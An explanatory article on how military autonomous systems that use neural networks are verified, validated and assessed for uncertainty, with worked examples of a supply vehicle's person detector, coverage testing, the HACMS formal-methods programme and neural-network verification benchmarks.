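# Verifying, validating and quantifying uncertainty in military autonomous systems that learn

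## What is being checked when a military system learns to see and decide?

Military autonomous systems are vehicles, vessels, aircraft and weapons that carry out a task without continuous human control. In many of the newer ones, a trained neural network interprets camera images, and sometimes another network picks the next move. These networks learn their rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers who have to show that such a system is fit for use check whether it meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must and must not do (verification), and whether the system and the specification itself serve the intended use under real conditions (validation). They also estimate how likely an output is to be wrong, and by how much (uncertainty quantification).

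### Autonomy, artificial intelligence and weapons

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence, terms people often use interchangeably. Autonomy is the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI is a means of getting the task done. An autonomous vehicle can run entirely on hand-written rules, without machine learning. AI can also work without autonomy, as in software that only advises a commander. A Pentagon official quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* placed the department's current tools in that category, since they do not select or strike targets on their own. That may change. According to the same article, targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor.

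The distinction affects testing. The Department of Defense evaluates an AI component mainly by measures of performance, such as the share of people a detector finds. For the whole autonomous system, it emphasises measures of effectiveness, which concern the mission, such as whether the supplies arrived without anyone being injured.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can step in and stop an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

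A semi-autonomous weapon may use software to find, track, identify and prioritise targets, as long as the operator selects the target or specific group of targets to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a missile that searches for any tank of a given model and attacks it would seem to be autonomous, even if its software is crude. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication, and adds that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement on the term as a critical gap now that the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons.

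The directive does not cover unarmed platforms. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a surveillance drone. The directive does not cover an unarmed supply truck of several tonnes either, although the truck can kill someone by running them over. The Department of Defense still recommends applying the directive's principles to autonomous systems that are not weapons, as best practice.

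Current programmes mix both kinds. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the US Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires, combat vehicles, resupply watercraft, breaching systems and reconnaissance, with a target of fiscal year 2028. This list describes the systems by their jobs, which does not reveal what kind of model each one uses. In 2026, the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) lists uses for them that include identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions.

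### One vehicle, three checks

Take an imaginary uncrewed ground vehicle that carries supplies along a gravel track. It must follow its route and stop for people. One line of its specification requires the person detector to find at least 99% of people within 40 metres in daylight images. Engineers run it on 10,000 images, each with one person in it, and it finds 9,930. That is 99.3%, so on this evidence the detector meets the requirement. (The evidence is statistical. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every case in a defined set, is a much stronger thing.)

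The vehicle then goes to a forward unit whose soldiers lie flat when they hear an engine. Every test image showed people standing or walking, and the vehicle does not stop for the soldiers on the ground. It has passed verification but failed validation. The fault is in the specification, so checking the vehicle against it more carefully would not have revealed the fault.

A system can also fail verification and still do its job. Suppose the specification requires a vehicle to stop 5 metres short of a person, but it stops at 4. If the soldiers who unload it find 4 metres safe and more convenient, the specification should probably be changed.

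Uncertainty quantification can give a different result from verification and validation. Suppose the detector attaches 99% confidence to every answer, including the 70 misses. That figure is about right on average, but it is useless to the rest of the vehicle because it doesn't show which images to slow down for. A different detector might find only 90% of people but report low confidence on nearly all the images it gets wrong. It would fail the specification, but a vehicle that brakes whenever confidence drops might be safer with it.

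Official usage matches these meanings fairly well. The glossary of the Department of Defense guidebook ties verification to the specification, and validation to the sponsor's operational need in the most realistic environment achievable. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US Air Force has traditionally made a similar division between developmental testing, which compares a system with its technical specifications, and operational testing, which measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it. The phrase "validation data" can mislead newcomers, because machine-learning engineers use it for a portion of the data that helps them tune a model during training, which has little to do with validation in the sense above.

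### Where learning enters the vehicle

The vehicle has four parts that matter here. Sensors (cameras, perhaps a laser scanner, satellite positioning, wheel-speed counters) turn the surroundings into numbers. Perception turns the numbers into a description, such as "track ahead, person at 17 metres, slightly left". Planning selects an action based on that description. Control converts the action into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure.

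Sensing, perception, planning and control can all use machine learning. Perception usually does, because nobody has managed to write down rules for what a person looks like in a picture. Sensors may contain small learned filters that clean up an image. Planning can mix learned and hand-written parts. In the Department of Defense's example of an autonomous ground vehicle, machine learning processes the camera video, the routing software may use complex hand-written rules, and another AI component combines the outputs of both to decide on braking, steering and signalling. Control mostly uses conventional feedback engineering, but a trained network can replace it, or replace planning and control together.

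A single vehicle's degree of autonomy can also change from moment to moment. In the department's example, a vehicle drives itself on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, and waits for a remote operator to steer it through. Testers therefore have to examine the handover as well as the driving.

Military writers describe the same chain as the observe-orient-decide-act loop. The department warns that delay, noise, miscalibration or failure in one stage can worsen in later stages, so an integrated system may fail even when every component works on its own. A half-metre perception error that is harmless on an open track is serious on a narrow bridge.

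### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds constants, and passes each result through a simple bend. The most common bend is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

One layer of the network computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the constants. The max changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The next layer does the same to h. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, but two inputs are enough to see what happens.

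Let a toy detector receive the warmth w of a patch in a thermal image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its height t in metres. It computes

h₁ = max(0, 2w − 1)
h₂ = max(0, t − 1)
score = h₁ + h₂ − 1

and reports a person if the score is above zero. A standing soldier with w = 0.9 and t = 1.7 gives h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0.7, and the score is 0.5: person. The same soldier lying down has t = 0.4, so h₂ drops to zero and the score is −0.2: no person.

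The formula also shows that the network will never detect a prone soldier, however warm. For anything a metre tall or less, h₂ is zero, and h₁ can never exceed 1, so the score can never rise above zero. This is a small formal verification, although the property it proves is undesirable. It was easy because each ReLU is either off or on, and within any one pattern of off and on the network is a linear formula. Two units allow at most four patterns, but a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ, which makes larger networks harder to verify.

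In practice, a training program sets the weights automatically. It uses training data, which are examples with the right answers attached, such as images in which a person has marked every human figure. The program compares the network's outputs with those answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Test data are further examples that the developers hold back to see how the network performs on data it was not trained on. Both usually come from the same collection. If that collection contains only standing people, a high test score gives no information about how well the network detects people lying down.

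Most of what follows concerns networks whose weights stay fixed after training. Some systems keep learning in use, so they differ slightly from the versions that were tested.

### Pre-trained models and their three roles

The person detector is a narrow network. Its developers trained it for one task, and it accepts one kind of input and gives one of a few possible answers. By contrast, a pre-trained multimodal model is a very large network that developers train on broad data of several kinds, such as captioned images and ordinary text, and that they or others then adapt to particular tasks. On the supply vehicle, such a model could do one of three jobs.

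In perception, the model responds to queries about the camera image. An operator can search for "people lying under a net" without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. The model's output goes to conventional planning software, which still decides whether to brake.

In planning, the model receives an instruction in words, such as "take the ammunition to the second bridge and keep away from the village", along with maps and images. It produces a series of steps, which conventional control software carries out. The plan may be sensible and legal but still not what the officer meant.

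In direct control, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In one common design, the model outputs motor commands as a string of symbols, much as it would output words. Software then converts the symbols into steering and speed, and there may be very little else between the model and the wheels.

For someone who has to verify the vehicle, the model's role probably matters more than its size. In the first role, engineers can count missed people by checking the model's output against labelled images. In the third, the model may produce no intermediate statement such as "person ahead", so engineers may only be able to check whether the vehicle slowed down. Training data are a difficulty in all three roles, because a team that adapts another company's model often lacks even the rough knowledge of the data it would have if it had collected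 its own images of people on tracks.

### Operating conditions and the closed loop

Every claim about the vehicle holds only within its operating conditions, the stated range of places, weather, targets, tasks and threats in which it has to work. For the supply vehicle these might be gravel tracks, daylight, dry weather and speeds up to 8 metres per second. Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon that has already gone through senior review needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. The last four are operating conditions and make a useful checklist. Enemy countermeasures are hard to specify in advance because the enemy chooses them.

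Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee called it a certainty that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Distribution shift can greatly change a model's average score even when the network stays the same. Suppose the vehicle's real detector finds 99.3% of standing people and 60% of prone ones. It scores 99.3% on a test set of standing people, but where half the people lie flat it scores 0.5 × 99.3 + 0.5 × 60, or just under 80%.

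Shift can occur inside or outside the stated operating conditions. If the conditions allow use in daylight but all the training images were taken around noon, a low morning sun is a shift that the developers should have covered. A user who drives the vehicle in snow, however, has taken it outside the conditions it was claimed to handle.

A detector score also leaves out the closed loop, the cycle in which the system senses, decides and acts, and its action changes what it senses next. Let the vehicle travel at v = 8 metres per second, take t = 0.5 seconds to react and brake at a = 4 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

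d = vt + v²/(2a) = 4 + 8 = 12 metres.

If someone steps out 17 metres ahead and the detector responds to the first image, the vehicle stops 5 metres short. The camera takes ten images a second, and for each one the detector misses, the vehicle travels another 0.8 metres before it brakes. Seven misses in a row add 5.6 metres, so the vehicle hits the person.

The detector's errors are not independent, so the probability of seven misses in a row can't be calculated by multiplying its 0.7% miss rate by itself, which would give 0.007⁷, or less than one in 10¹⁵. Successive images show nearly the same scene, and a figure that the detector missed because it was lying flat in one image will still be lying flat in the next. The true probability could be close to the chance of meeting such a figure at all. Steering errors can also compound, because a small error moves the vehicle towards the verge,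 where the camera's view of the track may be rare in the training data, and the next error may be larger.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The detector can be unsure for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. At 200 metres, a person and a fence post may each cover six grainy pixels, and more training on such images will not separate them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A soldier in a white snow suit may be sharp in the picture but unlike anything in the training data, in which case adding similar images to that data would help.

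A common way of telling them apart is to train several networks separately and compare their answers. Let p be the probability of "person" that each network gives, and p̄ the average over the networks. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between the networks.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right estimates the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. Suppose four networks all output 0.5 for the grainy blob. The total is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. For the snow suit, two networks output 0.95 and two output 0.05. The average and total are still 0.5 and 0.25, but now 0.0475 of the total is aleatoric and 0.2025 is epistemic. The vehicle should creep closer for a better look at the blob, but stop and call an operator for the snow suit. If it receives only the average, it cannot tell the two cases apart.

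The split between noise and ignorance is less clean than the equation suggests. What counts as noise depends on the equipment, since a thermal camera may resolve an ambiguity that an ordinary camera cannot. A worse problem is that disagreement between networks does not reveal ignorance they all share. Four networks trained only on images of standing people may all classify a soldier lying on the track as not a person, with high confidence.

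## Why do conventional engineering methods fall short?

Conventional assurance of safety-critical software depends on people specifying the software's behaviour in advance. Engineers state requirements, programmers turn them into code, reviewers read the code and testers run it. Engineers also analyse hazards to identify which failures could hurt someone, so that the most dangerous parts get the most scrutiny. The developer then freezes the design, and the customer accepts the same system that the testers examined.

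Civil aviation has a strict form of this routine. Under DO-178C, the guidance for certifying airborne software, engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests that check that code, and the test results. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that this tracing is required to show that the code fulfils every requirement and includes nothing extra that might do something nobody asked for.

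### A helicopter that withstood its attackers

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) took this approach about as far as anyone has on military vehicles. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted vehicle software that remote attackers could not break into, and it hired professional attackers to test it. At the start of the programme, they took control of a small quadcopter in flight. They also compromised Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter, within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018).

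Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) lists what they proved about the result. The software is memory-safe, which rules out a large family of attacks that corrupt a program's memory. It drops every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually causes the motor controller to act.

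The vehicles' mission computers ran seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs in separate partitions. Its developers had proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of code match their specification. Designing and writing the code took two person-years, and the proof took eleven more.

The attackers had six weeks and the full source code, but they failed to break in. In the next round, the researchers gave them administrator rights inside the partition that held the camera software. While the quadcopter was flying, the attackers completely wrecked the camera software, but the flight functions kept working. DARPA repeated the partition test on the helicopter with two pilots aboard, and the attackers again failed to get out of the partition. DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since, and it reported in 2025 that the Air Force would bring formal methods into its MQ-9 Reaper drone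 programme.

These proofs depend on assumptions. The researchers assumed the hardware was correct, and the helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. Fisher and colleagues also describe a C compiler that had a correctness proof, yet a testing tool found bugs in the parts that the proof assumed were correct.

The quadcopter's camera software drew boxes around objects of a chosen colour. The researchers proved that it could not interfere with anything else, but not that it drew the boxes correctly. That was enough because the flight software did not need the camera. The same proof would not be enough for a vehicle that learns, such as the supply vehicle, which has to act on what its detector reports. An authorised detector can send a valid "no person ahead" message when there is a person ahead.

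### No complete specification of a person

Fisher and colleagues suspect that seL4 took so much more effort than the compiler partly because correct behaviour is harder to specify for an operating-system core. A compiler's specification fits in a sentence: the output program must mean the same as the input program. A person detector is harder to specify than either. Engineers can require it to find 99% of people within 40 metres, but nobody can write out which arrangements of pixels show a person. Requirements tracing therefore stops at the first step, because there are no detailed requirements to connect to the weights.

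*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) calls this problem "specifiability". Developers control each line of ordinary software, but the complete behaviour of a model trained on millions of images is hard to capture. This lowers confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour.

In practice, labelled images take the place of the missing specification. The labels specify the right answer only for those images, so a network can get them all right by following the wrong rule. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a vehicle that might stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. If every red object in the test images is a stop sign, the tests will not expose this error. A code reviewer will not find it either, because the rule is in the network's weights.

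Writing more detailed requirements does not necessarily help. In another of the department's examples, engineers try to specify that a robot arm avoids objects while it picks up a tool. "The arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool". A list of objects to avoid will omit any that turn up later. If the engineers keep only the top-level requirement, the designer learns too little about what they want. This difficulty also affects autonomy with hand-written rules, since nobody knows all the situations in advance. Learning makes it worse by removing the written rules that a reviewer could have challenged.

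### Full coverage that reveals almost nothing

Testers measure how much of a program their tests have exercised. The aviation criterion for the most critical software is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain it with a decision of the form "A or B". Say the supply vehicle brakes if the detector reports a person (A) or an operator presses stop (B). MC/DC requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and three tests provide it:

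A true, B false: brake
A false, B true: brake
A false, B false: do not brake

The first and third tests differ only in A, and the second and third only in B. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the first test would have exposed the mistake. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 such tests, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 conditions, the minimum is generally 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 69 billion tests, or 22 years at 100 tests a second.

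Tests have to come from the requirements, so any code that the tests don't exercise is suspect because it may perform a function that no requirement specified. NASA also calls for 100% modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) in safety-critical software.

The toy detector from the previous section scores a patch by its warmth w and height t. Its code contains three decisions: whether each of the two max operations passes its input through, and whether the score is positive. Each decision has a single condition, so MC/DC requires only that it be true once and false once. A standing soldier (w = 0.9, t = 1.7) makes all three true, and a cold, low rock (w = 0.2, t = 0.4) makes all three false. The detector classifies both correctly, so these two tests achieve complete MC/DC with no failures, but they don't reveal that the detector misses every soldier who is lying down.

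Full code coverage is not much harder to reach in a larger neural network, because the same few lines of code run for every neuron. Adding neurons adds weights but no new branches. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, and they executed every line of code each time. Line coverage is a weaker criterion than modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The paper proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a set threshold for at least one input. By that measure, the same ten inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons in each network.

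Neuron coverage is more informative than line coverage, but it has a similar weakness. If a unit counts as covered whenever its output is above zero, the standing soldier input alone covers both units of the toy detector.

### Small changes and retraining

Engineers who load a beam with 10 kilograms and then 20 can usually assume that it will hold 15. Ordinary software can change its behaviour suddenly between two tested inputs, but it does so at conditions written in the code, where testers know to look. A neural network's behaviour can also change suddenly, but its code doesn't list the conditions under which this happens.

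Suppose a network scores an image of 10,000 pixels by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. A person would hardly notice if every pixel changed by 0.01. If the changes are randomly up or down, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, they all add up, and the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, a hundred times as much.

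Pei and colleagues searched for harmful changes in road images, varying only the lighting in their main experiment. Starting from 2,000 images, they found between 1,720 and 1,930 inputs for each of three driving networks on which that network disagreed with the other two. This shows that a correct answer on one image is weak evidence that a network will be correct on a nearly identical one. However, the networks are old, and a deliberate search does not measure how often bad lighting occurs on real roads.

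Retraining causes a different problem, because it can change answers that the developers meant to leave alone. When programmers correct a line of ordinary code, they can usually work out which functions depend on it and test those again. Suppose the toy detector's developers add pictures of prone soldiers, and training changes the height unit from max(0, t − 1) to max(0, t − 0.1). A prone soldier with w = 0.9 and t = 0.4 now scores 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1, so the detector finds him. But a cold fence post with w = 0.2 and t = 1.3, which used to score −0.7, now scores 0.2, so the vehicle will brake for the post. In a real network, training typically adjusts a great many weights at once, and developers have no reliable way to tell in advance which answers will change.

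Freezing the model avoids this but leaves it out of date when conditions change. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between the repeated, data-driven cycles of machine learning and aviation standards, which set fixed phases with documents at each gate. Models that keep learning in the field are even harder to assess. The Department of Defense describes their test results as a snapshot, and gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid anything brown.

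### Why a second network is a weak backup

Duplicating hardware works because the copies mostly fail for unrelated reasons. If two brake valves each fail once in 1,000 uses, both fail together about once in a million. Two copies of a neural network give the same answer to the same image, so the second gives no protection against the first one's errors. Copies of a hand-written program also share any bug, which is one reason conventional assurance puts so much effort into finding bugs before release.

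Training the second network separately helps, but both networks may still miss many of the same people. Suppose 1% of the people the vehicle meets are lying down, and each network misses 80% of those and 0.2% of everyone else. Each then misses about 1% of people overall. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same person 0.01% of the time. Because both have trouble with people lying down, the rate is actually about 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64%, which is 64 times as high.

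Shared errors also limit the method of Pei and colleagues, which finds faults by comparing networks. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a test set can activate every neuron and still miss an error that all the compared networks share. A laser scanner would probably be a better check than another camera network, because its failures have different causes.

### The official diagnosis

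At the Air Force's request, the National Academies examined these problems in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The report found that the Air Force was testing AI by ad hoc methods, without formal guidance, and could not yet incorporate AI successfully. Testers did not know which requirements to test against, which the report called a "fundamental and persistent challenge". It also found no clear boundary between developmental and operational testing for AI. Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI programme, had shown that models need retraining as operational conditions change, so testing had to continue after acceptance.

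The Department of Defense guidebook followed in September 2025, filling part of the gap in guidance and describing much the same problems. Requirements for autonomous behaviour are still often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. Testers cannot follow the reasoning of black-box components, so they do not know how these components will perform in situations they have not tested. The department adds that code coverage is important for software components but does not necessarily show that the whole system has been tested adequately.

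The second problem is the number of possible situations. The department estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, threats and teammates could easily combine into billions to trillions of cases. A trillion tests at one per second would take more than 31,000 years, so testers cannot cover every case before deployment and have to choose a sample. Traditional systems face much of the same variety, but their human operators notice the conditions and adjust. An autonomous system has to do that itself, and testers have to check that it can.

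### What still works

Conventional methods are still worth keeping despite these shortcomings. The National Academies committee considered the basic principles of systems engineering "equally applicable to AI" and recommended starting with them.

Hazard analysis still works because it does not require anyone to understand the network. Engineers start from the loss, here the vehicle hitting a person. They ask which actions could lead to it, such as braking too late, and then what could cause each action. A missed detection is one cause, but so are worn brakes and a delayed message. Some remedies are simple, such as driving more slowly. If someone steps out 17 metres ahead of the supply vehicle when it is travelling at 8 metres per second, the detector can miss six images and the vehicle can still stop in time. At 4 metres per second, the vehicle needs only 4 metres to stop, so the detector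 can miss 32. Slowing down does not help, though, if the detector never finds the person.

Modular design also remains useful, as in HACMS, where the flight functions kept working when the camera software failed. MC/DC is still useful for the hand-written code around the network. Engineers can trace requirements partly to the data, for example by linking a requirement to find prone people to the images that show them. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* suggests extending the existing aviation guidelines for aeronautical data to machine-learning data.

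Conventional methods mostly address the system around the network and do not establish whether the network itself gives the right answers. The Department of Defense lists hazard analysis as a method for problems with requirements, safety and integration, but not for black-box components. For those it lists ten other methods, including adversarial testing and runtime assurance (monitoring the system in operation, with a trusted fallback). The ten do not include formal verification, which contributed greatly to HACMS.

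## What can be proved about a neural network?

Neural network verification checks properties of a network's outputs, whereas the HACMS proofs did not cover whether the camera software's outputs were right. The basic question is whether the network's output f(x) satisfies a property P for every input x in a set X, where engineers choose X and P. A program called a verifier then looks for a proof or for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output violates P.

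The most common version is local robustness. X contains one given image and every image close to it, and P requires the network to give them all the same label. "Close" usually means that no pixel differs by more than ε. If ε is 1/255, each pixel can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. For a grey image of 10,000 pixels, that allows about 3^10,000 images. Testers can't run them all, so a guarantee requires reasoning about the network's weights.

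### From loose bounds to a proof

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y is never more than 2.5.

Bound propagation calculates lower and upper bounds on each quantity, layer by layer. The simplest form uses intervals. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 1, so y is at most 3. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and the interval calculation doesn't account for both depending on the same x₂.

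Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ fixes this. The first ReLU needs no split because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU is on, and y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second ReLU is off, and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. These two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Better bounds can sometimes avoid the split. When the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends:

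ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here l is −1 and u is 1, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding h₁ = x₁ + x₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which is at most 2.5. This equals the limit, so the property holds. If the limit were 2.4, the property would still hold, because the true maximum of y is 2, but the linear bound would be too loose to prove it.

An exact solver keeps splitting until every ReLU is fixed as on or off. Each case is then a linear formula, and standard optimisation software quickly finds its largest output. But n ReLUs can give 2ⁿ cases.

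There is probably no general way around this, because logic puzzles can be written as networks. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which equals 1 if any of them is true and 0 if none is. A network can add up many such conditions, and the verifier then has to determine whether any input satisfies them all. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 test problems that Edoardo Manino built in this way, with extra units to rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle, but the puzzles are NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves all problems of that kind quickly. NP-completeness describes the worst case, however, and networks that people train for a purpose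 are often easier to verify.

A branch-and-bound verifier first computes bounds for the whole of X. If they don't prove the property, it splits X in two, computes bounds for each part, and continues only with the parts that remain unproved. It can split on a ReLU, as above, or split the range of an input. In the example, interval bounds give y ≤ 2 when x₁ is at most 0.5. For larger x₁ they still give 3, but splitting that region at x₂ = 0.5 gives 2.5 on both sides. Interval bounds, the crudest kind, therefore prove the property once X is split into three boxes. Splitting input ranges suits networks with few inputs. For images, which have thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split on ReLUs.

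A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved actually holds, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, because a bound such as "at most 3" can be too loose to settle whether the property holds. Branch-and-bound can be both sound and complete for ReLU networks, but it may take too long to be practical.

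### Collision avoidance in 45 small networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It looks up the current encounter in a table that gives a score for each possible advisory. The table was too large for existing avionics, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), so researchers trained a neural network to approximate it. They later split the table and trained a small network for each part, which cut the running time to about that of a table lookup. In simulation, the compressed versions performed as well as the original.

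Simulation covers only the encounters that someone simulates. Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives answers for all the inputs between those entries.

The verification case uses 45 of these networks. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes each as having five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. The inputs include the distance to the other aircraft, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each ReLU can be on or off, so each network has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns.

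Ten properties state what the networks should do. One forbids the answer "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Another requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. These properties are far more useful than local robustness, because each covers a whole region of encounters that an engineer can describe in words. Engineers could write them because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, not pixels.

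Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked these properties with a solver that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output disagree. It might propose an input of −0.5 and an output of 0.3, which is impossible, and then repair one of them. It splits on a ReLU only when necessary, so it can often avoid splitting. Katz and colleagues reported that it could handle networks ten times as large as earlier techniques could. It was still slow; Ladner and colleagues note that the original runs took between seconds and days, and that some never finished.

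Verifiers now solve the same problems routinely. The current set has 186 queries, with four of the properties checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and the fastest of them completed many of the proofs in around two seconds. Much of this success depended on splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 queries that hold.

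The other 47 queries have counterexamples, so in some encounters the networks break the rules that their engineers wrote. Each counterexample gives engineers an exact encounter to examine. A proof covers only one advisory at a time, but whether the aircraft stay apart depends on the whole sequence of advisories and turns.

### How far verifiers get in 2026

ACAS Xu is one of the benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the regular track had 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, led by a team at the University of Illinois, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It uses branch-and-bound with linear bounds on a graphics processor. It also won in 2025, when it settled 2,575 queries (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International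 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The totals are not comparable because the 2026 competition had more benchmarks.

The 94% figure makes the field look slightly better than it is. Almost a third of the queries concern tiny networks that classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Without those queries, its share is 91%. Those who propose benchmarks also filter them, some by removing easy queries and others by removing images with known counterexamples, so the figure does not estimate the chance of verifying a new network. Results for individual benchmarks are more informative, and the table gives those that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN.

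| Task | Parameters | Time limit per query | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photos, large network (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photos, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photos, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
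| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The tool proved all 18 queries about a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third unsettled for transformers with fewer than 80,000, so size is clearly not the main obstacle. Part of the reason is that transformers (the design behind most pre-trained models) contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The set X also matters. Some queries about the large network change only one pixel, so most ReLUs probably stay on or stay off throughout X, as h₁ did in the example, and the verifier has little to split. One benchmark tests this idea by rewriting networks so that more of their ReLUs can switch while their outputs stay the same. SuperSimple settled 52 of its 120 queries, although α,β-CROWN still settled them all.

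The benchmark closest to the supply vehicle's person detector uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a family of networks that draw boxes around objects. The images measure only 52 by 52 pixels. The property requires that at least one box still finds the same object, with enough confidence, after any small change to the image. The winner proved 66 of 72 queries. That is encouraging, but a person 40 metres away would be barely recognisable in such a small image.

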